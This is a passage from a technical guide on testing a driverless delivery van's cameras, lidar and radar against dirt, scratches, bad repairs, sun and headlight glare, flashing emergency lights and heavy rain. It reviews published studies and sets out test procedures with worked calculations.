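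| Ice | Blurs or blocks | Scatters pulses | Absorbs strongly as it melts |
| Scratches | Scatter light | Weaken echoes | Matter mainly if deep or full of water |
| Bad repair | Changes the viewing angle | Changes the viewing angle | Filler or metal absorbs waves and bends the beam |

### How Virginia Tech made its samples

The fullest public test of such damage is in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), the report on NHTSA's sensor degradation project at Virginia Tech. The team studied lasting damage and dirt that is hard to remove, and left out rain and lighting because another project was covering them.

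The researchers looked for real samples in repair shops and scrapyards. They found some, such as a scratched bumper and a slightly misaligned radar with insects stuck to it, but not enough variety. They therefore made their own samples on removable plates, using acrylic for cameras and lidars and polyethylene for radars. The plates let them move the same damage from one sensor to another.

| Sample | What it imitates | Low | Medium | High |
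|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandblasted acrylic | Pits and scratches | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes |
| Clear shellac | A clear, uneven coating | 3 coats | 6 coats | 12 coats |
| Clear silicone sealant | Tree sap | 0.5 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm |
| Smoke from heated plastic | Film from plastics inside the car | 6.5 cm² of plastic | 29 cm² | 161 cm² |
| Green film | Tinted or discoloured glass | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
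| Asphalt patching compound | Road tar | 3.2 mm | 4.8 mm | 6.4 mm |
| Steel-filled epoxy | Metal-filled repair | 1.6 mm | 3.2 mm | 4.8 mm |
| Body filler and aluminium mesh | Bad repair, grime behind the bumper | Just below the mesh | Level with it | Covering it |

The radar tests also used clear epoxy and spruce needles in increasing density. Each sandblasting pass consisted of eight sweeps with the gun 38 cm from the plate. These procedures are repeatable up to a point, but "high" refers only to the most severe level for a given material, so ten passes of sandblasting and twelve coats of shellac do not necessarily block the same amount of light.

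The team chose these materials after stationary tests with a cone, a speed sign, a car and a pedestrian, 20 to 60 metres away. Two of its choices limit how far the results apply to the delivery van. The team left out salt when it cut the list to five materials per sensor group, although salt had a striking effect on lidar. In one analysis only one case produced any echoes, and their strength varied widely. The team also left out the pedestrian, because her dark clothing returned so little laser light that she would have complicated the comparison. All the later detection results are for cars, which are larger and easier to detect.

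### What the samples did to each sensor

For the moving tests, the researchers mounted four lidars, four radars and two cameras on the roof of a car. They drove towards and away from a second car of the same model, or weaved within their lane as they approached it while it was parked. Satellite positioning gave the true distance. The run log lists 40 runs, eight of them without any samples.

According to the log, each sensor was also tested with only one material above the low level. For example, the 128-beam lidar was tested with heavy sandblasting and the camera with heavy tint, so the study can't show how heavy scratches affect that camera.

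**Lidar.** At 13 metres, heavy sandblasting cut the number of points the 128-beam lidar recorded on the car by 97 per cent, from 2,050 to 62. The average echo strength fell from 24.1 to 4.9 on the sensor's own scale. On a lidar without a rotating head, even light sandblasting cut the count at about 20 metres from around 270 to 150.

Clear sealant had a smaller effect. At 13 metres, the second lidar returned 495 points without a plate and 428, 454 and 303 behind light, medium and heavy sealant. Another clean run with the same lidar at nearly the same distance returned 666 points. The two clean runs differ by more than the light or medium sealant seems to have removed, so only the figure for heavy sealant means much.

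Sixty-two points may not be enough for a detector to find a car. Stowe and colleagues used satellite positioning to draw a box around the car and then counted the points inside it. A detector on the road has to find the car without that help, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may hide part of the damage.

**Radar.** Body filler with mesh had some of the largest effects. A medium layer in front of one short-range radar cut its average measured echo strength from about −6 to −18 decibels (relative to a reflector of one square metre), or to about a sixteenth. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so if the loss applied at all ranges, the radar would have to be at half the distance to get the same echo.

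The metal mesh has holes of 3 to 4 mm. It interfered less with 77 gigahertz radars, whose waves are 3.9 mm long, than with 24 gigahertz radars, whose 12.5 mm waves pass less easily through such small holes. A result from one type of radar may therefore not hold for another, even behind the same bumper.

More filler did not always make results worse. In one fast test, the 24-gigahertz radar followed the car best behind the heaviest layer. Spruce needles raised the radar's average echo strength from about −6 to 8 decibels. Stowe and colleagues suggest that the samples removed weak echoes and left only the strong ones, mostly from the car, which may have made it easier to track. Average echo strength is a poor measure of damage by itself because it can rise while the number of echoes falls. The samples generally changed echo strength more than measured position, so the study supports absorption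 as a cause of error more than it supports bent beams.

**Camera.** Only one camera was suitable for analysis, a common automotive model that reports objects rather than raw images. Behind clear shellac, it failed to report the car at all in three of the four types of test. Stowe and colleagues count nine failures, three at each level of shellac. However, their run log shows that this camera was tested with shellac only at the low level, once in each type of test, which supports a count of three.

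Light sandblasting and all levels of tint left the camera's maximum range largely unchanged. Light sealant shortened it considerably in the fast weaving test, though a person glancing at the windscreen would probably worry more about the tint. The tint mainly absorbs light, whereas the shellac distorts it, and the results fit the contrast example above.

The team also simulated a bad repair by moving the camera to another car of similar size without recalibrating it. The new windscreen's angle differed by a few degrees and the camera's mounting height by a few centimetres. The camera detected the target car later and placed it a few metres from its true position, with the largest errors at long range. A tester who checks only whether a box appears in the image would miss this fault.

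### From a lost brake function to no effect

Stowe and colleagues then put the samples on three production cars and drove each towards a stationary soft dummy car at 40 km/h. They covered the radar and left the camera clear. In Vehicle 1, the collision warning and automatic braking both failed with 6 of the 14 samples tried:

- light and medium steel-filled epoxy (the team skipped the heavy version),
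- medium and heavy asphalt compound,
- heavy filler with mesh,
- heavy spruce needles.

In each case, the car did not respond to the dummy. In Vehicles 2 and 3, warning and braking worked with every sample. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, still worked in all three vehicles.

All three cars combined radar with a camera, so in Vehicles 2 and 3 the camera may have found the dummy alone. Their good results therefore do not show that their radars could detect the dummy through the samples. The outcome might be different at night or with mud on both sensors. The speed was also low. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 35 metres from 80 km/h, so a sensor that has lost half its range may pass a test at the lower speed and fail at the higher one.

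To test the cameras, the team drove Vehicles 1 and 3 at 56 km/h and checked whether each vehicle detected the lane lines. Even with a clean camera, Vehicle 1 missed the dashed yellow line on its left about 60 per cent of the time, so the effect of dirt on that result is hard to measure. Tint, sealant and shellac made its detection of both lines much worse. Vehicle 3 performed better, but shellac and the heavier sandblasting caused many errors.

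On Vehicle 3, twelve coats of shellac caused fewer errors than three or six. The researchers noticed fewer air bubbles in the thickest coating and think that the bubbles distorted the light. The number of coats was therefore a poor measure of severity, and a tester who tried only the twelve-coat sample would have passed a camera that fails behind a thinner coating.

The cars also differed in whether they warned the driver. To see whether Vehicle 1 would detect that its radar was blocked, the team repeated the test with heavy steel-filled epoxy. The car displayed a fault only after about three tests, or 15 minutes. It then showed that cruise control was unavailable and that the collision warning and braking were off. The functions returned after the researchers removed the sample and restarted the car. Vehicle 3 displayed warnings during the tests although its braking still worked. Vehicle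 2 displayed none, and its braking never failed.

Manufacturers told the team that they switch off an assistance function when a check shows it has degraded, because the driver remains responsible. This is reasonable in a car with a driver, but the van has no driver, so its monitor has to bring it to a safe stop in time.

Each of these outcomes comes from very few runs, and the team drove once per sample in the lane-line tests. The tests show that the same dirty plate can disable one car and leave another unaffected, but there were too few runs to estimate a failure rate for any of the three.

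### Adding dirt to recorded images

Adding simulated dirt to existing recordings is much cheaper. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) does this for nuScenes, a public set of city drives recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. The original labels still apply, so a tester can run a detector on the clean and altered versions of the same scene and compare the scores.

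For dirt, their program divides each image into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and places patches in them at random, with stronger patches where the image is bright. It adds three layers of patches to the original pixel values:

*new pixel = old pixel + opacity × (layer 1 + layer 2 + layer 3)*

The program clips results to the range 0 to 255, the limits of the image format. An opacity of 0.1 gives light dirt, and 0.3 gives heavy dirt.

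To simulate water, the program smears the image in one direction and then mixes in a layer of drops. At an opacity of 0.3, a new pixel is 70 per cent smeared image and 30 per cent drop. Kumar and colleagues also overlay photographs of scratches on the images, and they use dirt outlines from *WoodScape* to blur patches into a thin haze.

The levels of different effects are not comparable. Kumar and colleagues measured how much each effect altered the images using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Dirt lowered the index by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at its three levels, and water lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45. "Light" dirt therefore changes an image about as much as "heavy" water, and the first two levels of water hardly differ. The haze lowered the index by only 0.074. A small change in the index does not guarantee a small effect on a detector, and the clear shellac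 is a reminder of this.

These alterations lowered the mAP of BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar, by 14 per cent, from 56.6 to 48.6. The figure is hard to interpret because Kumar and colleagues do not say which effect or level caused the fall. An average over light haze and heavy dirt could hide a collapse under heavy dirt. If they altered only the camera images, the clean lidar data would also have reduced the loss. The result shows that such alterations affect the detector, but not how much dirt it can tolerate.

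Anyone who uses the masks to test a tracker should also keep each mask fixed throughout a drive. If the program draws new random patches for every frame, a pedestrian hidden in one frame may reappear in the next, and the tracker will do better than it would behind real mud.

### Real dirt and the missing comparison

Researchers have photographed real dirty lenses for years, mostly to train software that recognises dirt and starts a washer. *SoilingNet* (2019) describes such software for surround-view cameras, and *WoodScape* published labelled images of dirty lenses. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each is dirty. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) says that data remain scarce and calls the *WoodScape* set the first of its kind to be published.

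These datasets mainly test whether software can find the dirt, so a high score doesn't show how many pedestrians a detector misses behind it. To measure how much dirt reduces detection, a tester needs the same scene through a clean lens and a dirty one. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) explains that a single camera cannot supply both in real driving, so one of the groups that made the early datasets turned to artificial dirt.

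*TiledSoilingNet* mentions earlier researchers who mounted two lenses side by side, dripped water on one and kept the other clean. The two views differ slightly, but labels for the clean image can be transferred to the dirty one. The same setup would work with mud.

*Learned split-spectrum metalens for obstruction-free broadband imaging in the visible* (2026) studies flat lenses that focus light with microscopic surface structures, including one designed to suppress obstructions near the lens. In a laboratory experiment, imitation dirt placed close to three prototype lenses reduced a detector's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 by 84, 73 and 30 per cent. The spread suggests that the optics can matter as much as the dirt. But the test used only ten images, and the scores on clean images were already low, at roughly 22, 11 and 24 out of 100, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to how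 dirt would affect a car camera.

A tester therefore cannot look up how often a detector misses pedestrians when, say, mud covers 20 per cent of the lens, and has to measure this on the actual vehicle.

### A procedure for testing with dirt

The following steps use the van's camera and lidar as the main example.

1. **Choose the material.** The van's routes suggest mud in autumn and dried road salt in winter. Before mixing either, the tester should collect some real dirt from vans at the depot. One expert whom Stowe and colleagues interviewed recommends clear sticky tape for taking samples from behind a bumper. For the mixture, dust of a known grain size and a fixed weight of water are easier to repeat than soil from the yard. Wet and dry mud need separate tests, above all for the radar.

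2. **Apply it in a repeatable way.** The tester sprays a fixed amount from a fixed distance onto a removable plate of the same material as the sensor cover, and lets it dry for a fixed time. Three plates per level show how much the results vary between plates that are supposed to be identical. The comparison also needs a *clean* plate. Clear acrylic reflects about 8 per cent of the light, so a lidar loses some 15 per cent of its echo to the plate alone. In the moving tests at Virginia Tech, the clean runs used no plate, although the team had earlier found no significant difference between its plates and original parts.

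3. **Measure the plate.** A photograph against an evenly lit white screen gives the coverage, which is the share of the plate that is dirty. A light meter behind the plate, with and without the dirt, gives the share of light that passes. The tester should take one reading with the meter right behind the plate and another through a narrow tube aimed at the lamp, because the tube excludes most scattered light. If the first reading is 90 per cent and the second 60, the plate mostly scatters and will lower the contrast. For lidar, the lamp and meter have to work at the laser's infrared wavelength. For radar, the tester measures the drop in the echo from a metal reflector. These values, and not the number of coats, define the severity level.

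4. **Put the dirt where it matters.** As *SoilingNet* points out, detection may still work well in the clean parts of a picture. From the van's camera, 1.5 metres above the road, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away extends from 0.3 degrees above the horizon to 2.1 degrees below it. A blob in front of the sky will hardly affect her, while one in this narrow band may hide her. The tester should place the same blob in the middle of the band, at the side where pedestrians step off the kerb, and in the sky as a control. A film goes over the whole plate. The recorded image, and not the look of the windscreen from outside, shows whether the dirt is in the right place.

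5. **Drive the same approach with clean, dirty and cleaned covers.** A pedestrian dummy stands at a surveyed point, and the tester records the reliable detection range each time. Another clean run at the end shows whether the light or anything else has changed in the meantime. For the cleaned condition, the van has to use its own washer on a dirty cover, because wiping a plate by hand tests the cloth. The test should include ice if the washer has to remove it, and enough washes to find out when the tank runs dry.

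Suppose the range is 70 metres with a clean cover, 30 with mud and 45 after a wash. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the van needs 23 metres to stop, so it can stop before the dummy even with mud on the cover. On a wet road, where it may brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres and hits the dummy if the cover is muddy. After the wash, the van can stop in time on the wet road, but the range is still 25 metres shorter than with a clean cover. The washer may have removed the lumps of mud and spread the rest into a thin film, so the tester should check for scattered light before deciding that the lens is clean.

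## Low sun, headlights and other glare

A thin film on the windscreen that does little harm under a grey sky can hide a pedestrian when low sun shines on it. Drivers call this glare, but they also use the word for the white patch around the sun, the flash at the end of a tunnel and the shine on a wet road. These effects have different causes, so a fix for one may do nothing for another, and a developer cannot work out what went wrong from a test log that records only "glare".

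### What glare does to a camera

The simplest effect is saturation. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association models a pixel like this:

*pixel value = luminance × exposure time × gain × fixed factors for the chip and colour filter*

Luminance is the brightness of a surface in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). In an ordinary image, a pixel's value cannot exceed 255. If the camera's settings, including gain (electronic amplification), turn every 20 cd/m² into one step, all surfaces above 5,100 cd/m² are recorded as 255, and a white lorry at 6,000 cd/m² cannot be distinguished from a cloud behind it at 9,000 cd/m².

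Stray light can degrade an image without saturating any pixels. In *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace "veiling glare" to light scattered by imperfect lens surfaces and coatings. In a car, the windscreen scatters light too. The scattered light forms a pale veil that can reach parts of the image far from the sun and is hard to remove afterwards. Using simplified lenses, Qian and colleagues found that a program trained only to correct lens blur failed when veiling glare was present, and that adding a separate haze-removal program produced artefacts.

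Some light also bounces between the glass surfaces and forms ghost images, often discs or streaks. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), a study of spacecraft cameras, simulates them along the line through the light source and the centre of the image. When a car camera points at the horizon and the sun is above it, ghosts on the opposite side of the centre appear over the road. If each coated surface reflects 0.5 per cent of the light, light that reflects twice keeps 1/40,000 of its strength. If the sun is 400,000 times as bright as the road, a sharply focused ghost would still be ten times as bright as the road, though most ghosts are out of focus and fainter.

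At a tunnel exit, the camera's exposure control causes the problem. In the association's model, the camera compares the average brightness of the previous frame with a target and adjusts the exposure of the next one. Suppose the tunnel walls have a luminance of 50 cd/m² and the road outside has a luminance of 5,000 cd/m². The exposure has to fall by a factor of 100. A gradual control that changes it by 10 per cent per frame needs 44 frames, or about 1.5 seconds at 30 frames per second. At 50 km/h, the delivery van travels 20 metres in that time.

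A faster exposure control would shorten this but would not help before the exit. While the exit fills only 5 per cent of the picture, it can add at most 5 per cent of the maximum pixel value to the average, however bright it is. If the camera is set to an average of 20 per cent, it raises the exposure until the dark walls supply the rest, and everything above about 320 cd/m² turns white, including a lorry that has broken down just outside. The camera needs a wider dynamic range, which is the span between the darkest and brightest surfaces it can record together. Many cameras widen it by combining a long exposure with a short one.

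Wet roads reflect sunlight into the lower half of the image, and a sunshade above the camera does not block it. Flat water reflects about 3 per cent of sunlight when the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon and about 35 per cent when it is at 10 degrees. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes how an overexposed area of road can make lane markings impossible to detect. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds snow and ice to the list of reflecting surfaces.

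### A worked example of lost contrast

A pedestrian stands between the van and a low sun, so the camera sees the shaded side of her coat. The coat has a luminance of 200 cd/m² and the road behind her 1,000. The contrast is therefore 800/1,200, or 0.67. A uniform veil adds the same amount to both surfaces:

*contrast = (1,000 − 200) / (1,000 + 200 + 2 × veil)*

| Veil (cd/m²) | Coat with veil | Road with veil | Contrast |
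|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,400 | 0.40 |
| 1,400 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 0.20 |
| 3,400 | 3,600 | 4,400 | 0.10 |

The difference stays at 800 cd/m² in every row, but a stronger veil leaves fewer steps to record it because the camera has to fit a brighter scene into the same 255 steps. Suppose the camera always exposes so that the road comes out at 200. Without the veil, the coat comes out at 40, which is 160 steps darker. With the strongest veil, the exposure has to be 4.4 times shorter, and the coat is only 36 steps darker than the road. The random noise in the pixels does not shrink along with this difference. Software that estimates the veil and subtracts it can stretch the 36 steps out again, but it stretches the noise as well.

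The same veil of glare can reduce contrast much more at night than by day. Suppose the van's headlights give a pale coat a luminance of 1.5 cd/m² against a road at 0.5 cd/m², a contrast of 0.5. Oncoming headlights that add a veil of 4 cd/m² reduce the contrast to 0.1. In the daylight scene, the same veil would lower the contrast by less than 0.01.

### Why lidar suffers and radar does not

Sunlight contains infrared, so it also reaches a lidar's receiver. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association describes two ways this can make a lidar miss objects. Strong, steady infrared can saturate the light detector, much as bright light saturates a camera pixel. Weaker infrared raises the noise until a faint echo no longer stands out. A filter blocks other wavelengths, but the receiver cannot separate sunlight at the laser's wavelength from the echo.

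Sunlit surfaces also reflect infrared, so they can add noise even when the sun is not shining into the lidar. A pale wall can do this when the sun is behind the van and a driver would notice no glare. Reflections inside the lidar can also produce ghost points, but the association considers this rare and leaves it out of its scenarios. Lidar largely avoids the tunnel problem because it emits its own light and does not need to set an exposure from the scene's average brightness.

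Glare doesn't affect radar, which works at much lower frequencies than visible light. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues give 76 to 81 gigahertz for car radar and 400 to 790 terahertz for visible light, a difference of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 times. The van may still miss a pedestrian in glare if its software ignores a stationary radar echo until the camera confirms it, so the test has to include the combined output of the radar and camera.

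### What sun-glare studies have found

Public studies show that glare makes detectors miss objects, but they are less clear about how often. *GLARE* (2022) introduced a set of traffic-sign images taken in sun glare. Common detectors trained on LISA, an older set of sign images, did much worse on such scenes, and training with glare images improved their results significantly. Images from one collection tend to share cameras and roads as well as glare, so some of that gain may come from familiarity with those cameras and roads. A developer who retrains a detector this way should test it on glare images recorded elsewhere.

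*FlareX* (2025) shows pictures in which lens flare caused a detector to miss bicycles and motorcycles or mistake bicycles for motorcycles. Removing the flare with software corrected these errors. These selected examples show that the problem exists, but they can't be used to estimate a miss rate.

*LightsOut* (2025) improves flare removal by first reconstructing the area just outside the picture, where the light source often is. It reports better results from the detector YOLOv11, especially for objects inside the flare. The method works less well when the whole image is bright or when the flare fills much of it, and a low sun straight ahead may well cause both.

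*How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that its own method improves detection, recognition, tracking, distance estimation and lane finding. But according to *Robust Glare Detection* (2021), the appearance of glare depends on the camera, its shutter speed and its exposure, so a good result on one camera is weak evidence for another.

There is also some evidence from complete cars. UNC and Duke (2023), two US universities, cite earlier research in which the sun's position seemed to affect whether a car with driver assistance warned its driver correctly. A tester who needs a detection range for a sun 8 degrees high and straight ahead will have to measure it.

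### Flashing emergency lights

Street lamps make glare come and go. *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (2025) selected night drives in Zurich in which each lamp caused a burst of flare as the car passed underneath. An event camera reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. The flashing lights of emergency vehicles make glare change faster, and these vehicles often stand in a traffic lane with people walking around them.

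*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured how emergency lights affect object detectors. The study was prompted by 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. In the main experiment, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 recorded a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds. Blue and red emergency lights on the Civic were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the last 15. The researchers then ran four public detectors on every frame.

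The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed steady above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, falling below 0.4 in YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. In one pair of frames, SSD's confidence was 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them. The fluctuations also appeared in recordings from six other driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone.

To check that the lamp was responsible, Feldman and colleagues measured how quickly the detectors' confidence rose and fell. The confidence of all four detectors varied with a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second, but only while the lamp was on. A light sensor aimed at the same lamp in the laboratory showed the same peak. This match is good evidence that the lamp caused the variation, and better evidence than a drop in average confidence, which passing clouds or a change of focus could also have caused.

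The strength of the effect depends on the lamp. The team tried seven flash patterns on each of two lamps, one blue and one blue-and-red. Faster R-CNN still gave the car a confidence of 0.9 or more in 90 per cent of the frames with the blue lamp, but its confidence was below 0.4 in 20 per cent of the frames with the blue-and-red lamp.

Darkness makes the effect worse, as one would expect from the contrast example. The researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away in ten recordings, 15 minutes apart, from daylight into night. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in the brightest recording and 0.59 in full darkness. The stated light level for the brightest recording, 160,000 lux, is hard to believe because direct midday sun gives little more than 100,000, but the comparison between day and night does not depend on the exact figure.

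The study is weaker evidence of how a car would behave. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector, and the public detectors they tested were trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, rather than on driving data. They warn that their findings may not explain the crashes. However, NHTSA told them that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had failed to respond properly to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances.

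Three common trackers did not remove the swings in confidence. However, a tracker may continue an object's path while confidence dips, so the published curves of confidence over time do not show how often a path broke off.

How much the lost frames matter depends on how they are spread. In a ten-second approach filmed at 36 frames per second, a detector that misses the car in 20 per cent of frames loses it in 72. If the losses follow the lamp's cycle, they form 13 gaps of five or six frames each, and at 50 km/h the van travels about two metres during each gap. If the 72 frames are consecutive, the gap lasts two seconds and the van travels 28 metres. A tester should therefore report the longest gap as well as the share of frames lost.

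Feldman and colleagues found that existing flare-removal programs improved the pictures but did not significantly improve detection, and were too slow for driving. Their system, Caracetamol, runs the original detector alongside a retrained copy that also receives a cleaned-up picture, and combines the results. It raised the average confidence by 0.20 for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and the lowest confidence by 0.33. These figures are probably optimistic, because the test videos came from the same YouTube collection that helped to train the clean-up program. The listed measures also cover only confidence in cars that are present, so they would not show any false detections added by combining two detectors.

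### Measuring the camera by itself

A laboratory can measure how much stray light, or flare, a camera produces before it is tested on the road in low sun. A common method is to photograph a large, evenly lit white board with a hole in it that leads into a black box. Almost no light comes out of the hole, so any light the camera records there is stray light. If the hole reads 2 and the board reads 100 after the camera's reading in total darkness is subtracted from both, the flare is 2 per cent.

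ISO 18844, *Photography — Digital cameras — Image flare measurement* (2017), standardises flare measurement for digital cameras in general. IEEE 2020-2024, which grew out of the P2020 project, is more relevant to cars. IEEE (2025) approved it in December 2024, published it on 21 March 2025 and lists it as active. It covers flare, dynamic range, noise and flicker, among other properties. Image Engineering, a maker of test equipment whose engineers contributed to the standard, says it also includes "contrast transfer accuracy" and a contrast-to-noise ratio. These two measures are the closest to the loss in the worked example.

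According to the IEEE Standards Association's *P2020* page, the standard is meant to let car makers and their suppliers measure and compare cameras in the same way. This helps a buyer reject a poor lens early, but it does not give a miss rate, which also depends on the detector.

A single flare percentage is also a poor guide to glare from the sun, a tiny, extremely bright source in one direction. The van's developer should repeat the measurement with a small, strong lamp at many angles, both inside and just outside the picture. The camera should sit behind its own windscreen, since much of the stray light may come from the glass.

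### The Japanese scenarios for overexposure

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association turns saturation into driving scenarios in version 4.0 of its framework. The parameters fall into its usual three groups:

- **Vehicle and sensor:** aperture, shutter speed, gain and dynamic range.
- **Surroundings:** sunlight, headlights, reflections from wet roads and other bright backgrounds.
- **Object:** highly reflective surfaces and parts that emit light.

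The tester varies these in four scenarios on a straight road: a vehicle cuts in ahead, a vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals another, a vehicle ahead brakes, or the test car keeps its lane while glare affects the markings. The second scenario is the hardest for exposure control, because a dark lorry that moves aside may suddenly uncover a bright sky.

All four come from scenarios for automated lane keeping, and none includes a pedestrian, although the association's lidar scenarios for rain do. Someone testing a city van has to add a person at the kerb and a person crossing the road.

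A separate annex on checking simulators against real cameras defines a blown-out pixel as one above 80 per cent of the maximum value, which includes pixels that are close to saturation. In one test, a car approaches a stationary large vehicle outside a tunnel at about 10 or 30 km/h. The tester repeats this, for instance, three times each in clear weather and light cloud, and records how many pixels are blown out and for how long. Another test lines up the sun with a traffic light and checks the reported colour.

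The association offers these numbers as a reference, not as final values. The low speeds are fine for comparing a simulator with a camera, but tests at these speeds can miss a slow exposure control. In the 1.5 seconds from the tunnel example, a car travels only about 4 metres at 10 km/h, compared with about 20 metres at 50 km/h.

### A track test for the van

Euro NCAP, the European programme for rating car safety, includes sun and headlight glare in its 2026 requirements. But manufacturers often demonstrate such perception conditions with data from public roads, according to Perez and colleagues, whose own track tests covered darkness and not glare. A tester who wants controlled results can start from this plan, with a pedestrian dummy on a level, open surface:

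| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Sun height | 3, 8 and 15 degrees |
| Sun bearing from the camera's line of sight | 0, 20 and 180 degrees |
| Windscreen | Clean; thin film with measured scatter |
| Exposure | Automatic; locked |
| Object distance | Approach from 100 metres, recording where detection becomes reliable |

The first four factors give 36 combinations, or 108 runs if each is run three times. The sun's movement limits how many runs fit in a day. Around the equinox in Berlin, the sun rises or sinks by about 9 degrees an hour, so it stays within one degree of a chosen height for 13 minutes, which is enough for four three-minute runs. Using three heights at both sunrise and sunset gives 24 runs a day, so the whole plan takes four and a half cloudless days. The tester should alternate clean and dirty runs within each 13-minute window, because otherwise a change in the sun could look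 like an effect of the dirt. The sun's bearing also changes by about 12 degrees an hour, so the tester has to mark out the driving line again for each window.

The sun's height alone is a poor measure of how severe the glare is, because haze can make the sun much weaker at the same height. Testers can measure the veiling glare in each recording if they place a white board and a black box with a hole in it beside the dummy. Both objects should be small enough and far enough to the side that they don't help the detector find the dummy.

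On a level road, the sun is rarely directly behind the pedestrian. Seen from the van's camera 40 metres away, the top of her head is only 0.3 degrees above the horizon, well below the lowest sun in the plan. These runs therefore mainly test stray light, ghosts and exposure. The tester needs an uphill road or a wet surface to put the saturated area behind her.

When the detector misses the dummy, two extra runs help to find the cause. In the first, preferably with the van standing still at the distance where the miss occurred, an assistant holds a board on a pole so that its shadow covers the windscreen in front of the camera while the dummy stays in the sun. If detection returns, stray light or ghosts caused the miss; if not, the backlit scene itself is too difficult for the detector. The second run, with locked exposure, shows whether the automatic control set the exposure badly, provided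 the locked setting records both the coat and the road without saturation.

At night, a parked car beside the dummy can supply the glare, first with dipped headlights and then with full beam. For emergency lights, the tester should use several lamps and flash patterns and start each approach at a random point in the flash cycle. At 1.3 flashes per second and 50 km/h, the van covers almost 11 metres between flashes, so if every run started at the same point in the cycle, the dark and bright phases would always occur at the same distances.

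## Heavy rain and spray

Testers have to wait for a low sun, but they can make rain at any hour with a pump and a row of nozzles, and several proving grounds have built rain plants to do this. However, at the same rainfall rate, such as 50 millimetres per hour, artificial rain may block far more or far less light than natural rain, mainly because the drops differ in size. Two detectors that pass rain tests at the same rate may therefore have faced quite different conditions.

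### Drop size, fall speed and lost light

Rain rate is the depth of water that would collect on level ground in an hour. *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance* (Li, Bamminger and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.5 to 5 mm as the typical range of drop diameters. Larger drops fall faster because they are heavier relative to their air resistance. A 0.5 mm drop falls at about 2 metres per second, a 2 mm drop at 6.5 and a 5 mm drop at about 9.

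A rain gauge measures volume, but the light that a drop intercepts depends on its cross-section. Suppose that one shower of 50 mm/h consists entirely of 2 mm drops and another, at the same rate, of 0.5 mm drops. Each small drop holds 1/64 of the water and falls at about a third of the speed, so about 200 times as many are in the air at once. Each intercepts 1/16 as much light, so together they intercept 13 times as much. For drops of a single size, the loss per metre is:

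*β = 1.5 × rain rate / (fall speed × drop diameter)*

The share of light that travels a distance *d* without meeting a drop is *e^(−βd)*, with all quantities in metres and seconds. Of the light from a pedestrian 40 metres away, 94 per cent gets through the shower of large drops and 43 per cent through the shower of small ones. Natural rain contains drops of different sizes, and they tend to be larger when the rain is heavier, so β usually rises more slowly than the rain rate.

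Drops also scatter daylight into a camera's lens. Li and colleagues describe the loss and the added light together with Koschmieder's model of visibility:

*observed brightness = clear brightness × e^(−βd) + air brightness × (1 − e^(−βd))*

In rain of about 100 mm/h with 1 mm drops, β is roughly 0.01 per metre. If the coat and wall from the salt-film example, with brightnesses of 40 and 60, are 40 metres away and the rain-filled air has a brightness of 100, their brightnesses in the image become 60 and 73. The contrast falls from 0.2 to 0.1, as it did behind the salt film. Unlike the film's effect, the effect of rain grows with distance.

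*The impact of rain on image quality* reports that artificial rain of 38 mm/h reduced the signal-to-noise ratio by 45 per cent at 40 metres and the contrast between object and background by up to 70 per cent at 30 metres. These figures measure image quality, and a detector may still work with losses this large or fail with much smaller ones.

A lidar pulse crosses the rain twice, so the rain multiplies its echo by *e^(−2βd)*, on top of the usual loss with the square of the distance. With β at 0.01 per metre, a lidar that detects a pedestrian up to 60 metres away in clear air reaches only about 40 metres in the rain. If a dirty film also halves the echo, the range drops to 31 metres, which separate tests of the film and the rain would not reveal.

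Rain absorbs and scatters radar waves much less, but the effect is still measurable. Li and colleagues cite a simulation in which rain of 150 mm/h cut a radar's detection range to 45 per cent of normal. Raindrops also return echoes. The beam widens with distance and takes in more drops, so by the formula in Li's paper the ratio of the object's echo to the rain's echo falls with the square of the distance. For a pedestrian 100 metres away, the ratio is a quarter of what it would be at 50 metres.

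### False lidar echoes from raindrops

Weaker echoes leave fewer points in the lidar's point cloud. Drops also reflect the laser, which adds points where there is no object. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has a separate model for this effect.

A raindrop close to the sensor can return a stronger echo than a pedestrian farther away. Suppose the van's laser beam is 10 mm wide at a distance of 2 metres, where it hits a 2 mm drop. The drop covers 4 per cent of the beam and returns, say, 2 per cent as much light as a white surface of the same size would. The pedestrian stands 40 metres away in a dark coat that reflects 10 per cent. Because echoes weaken with the square of the distance, the drop's echo is about three times as strong as the pedestrian's.

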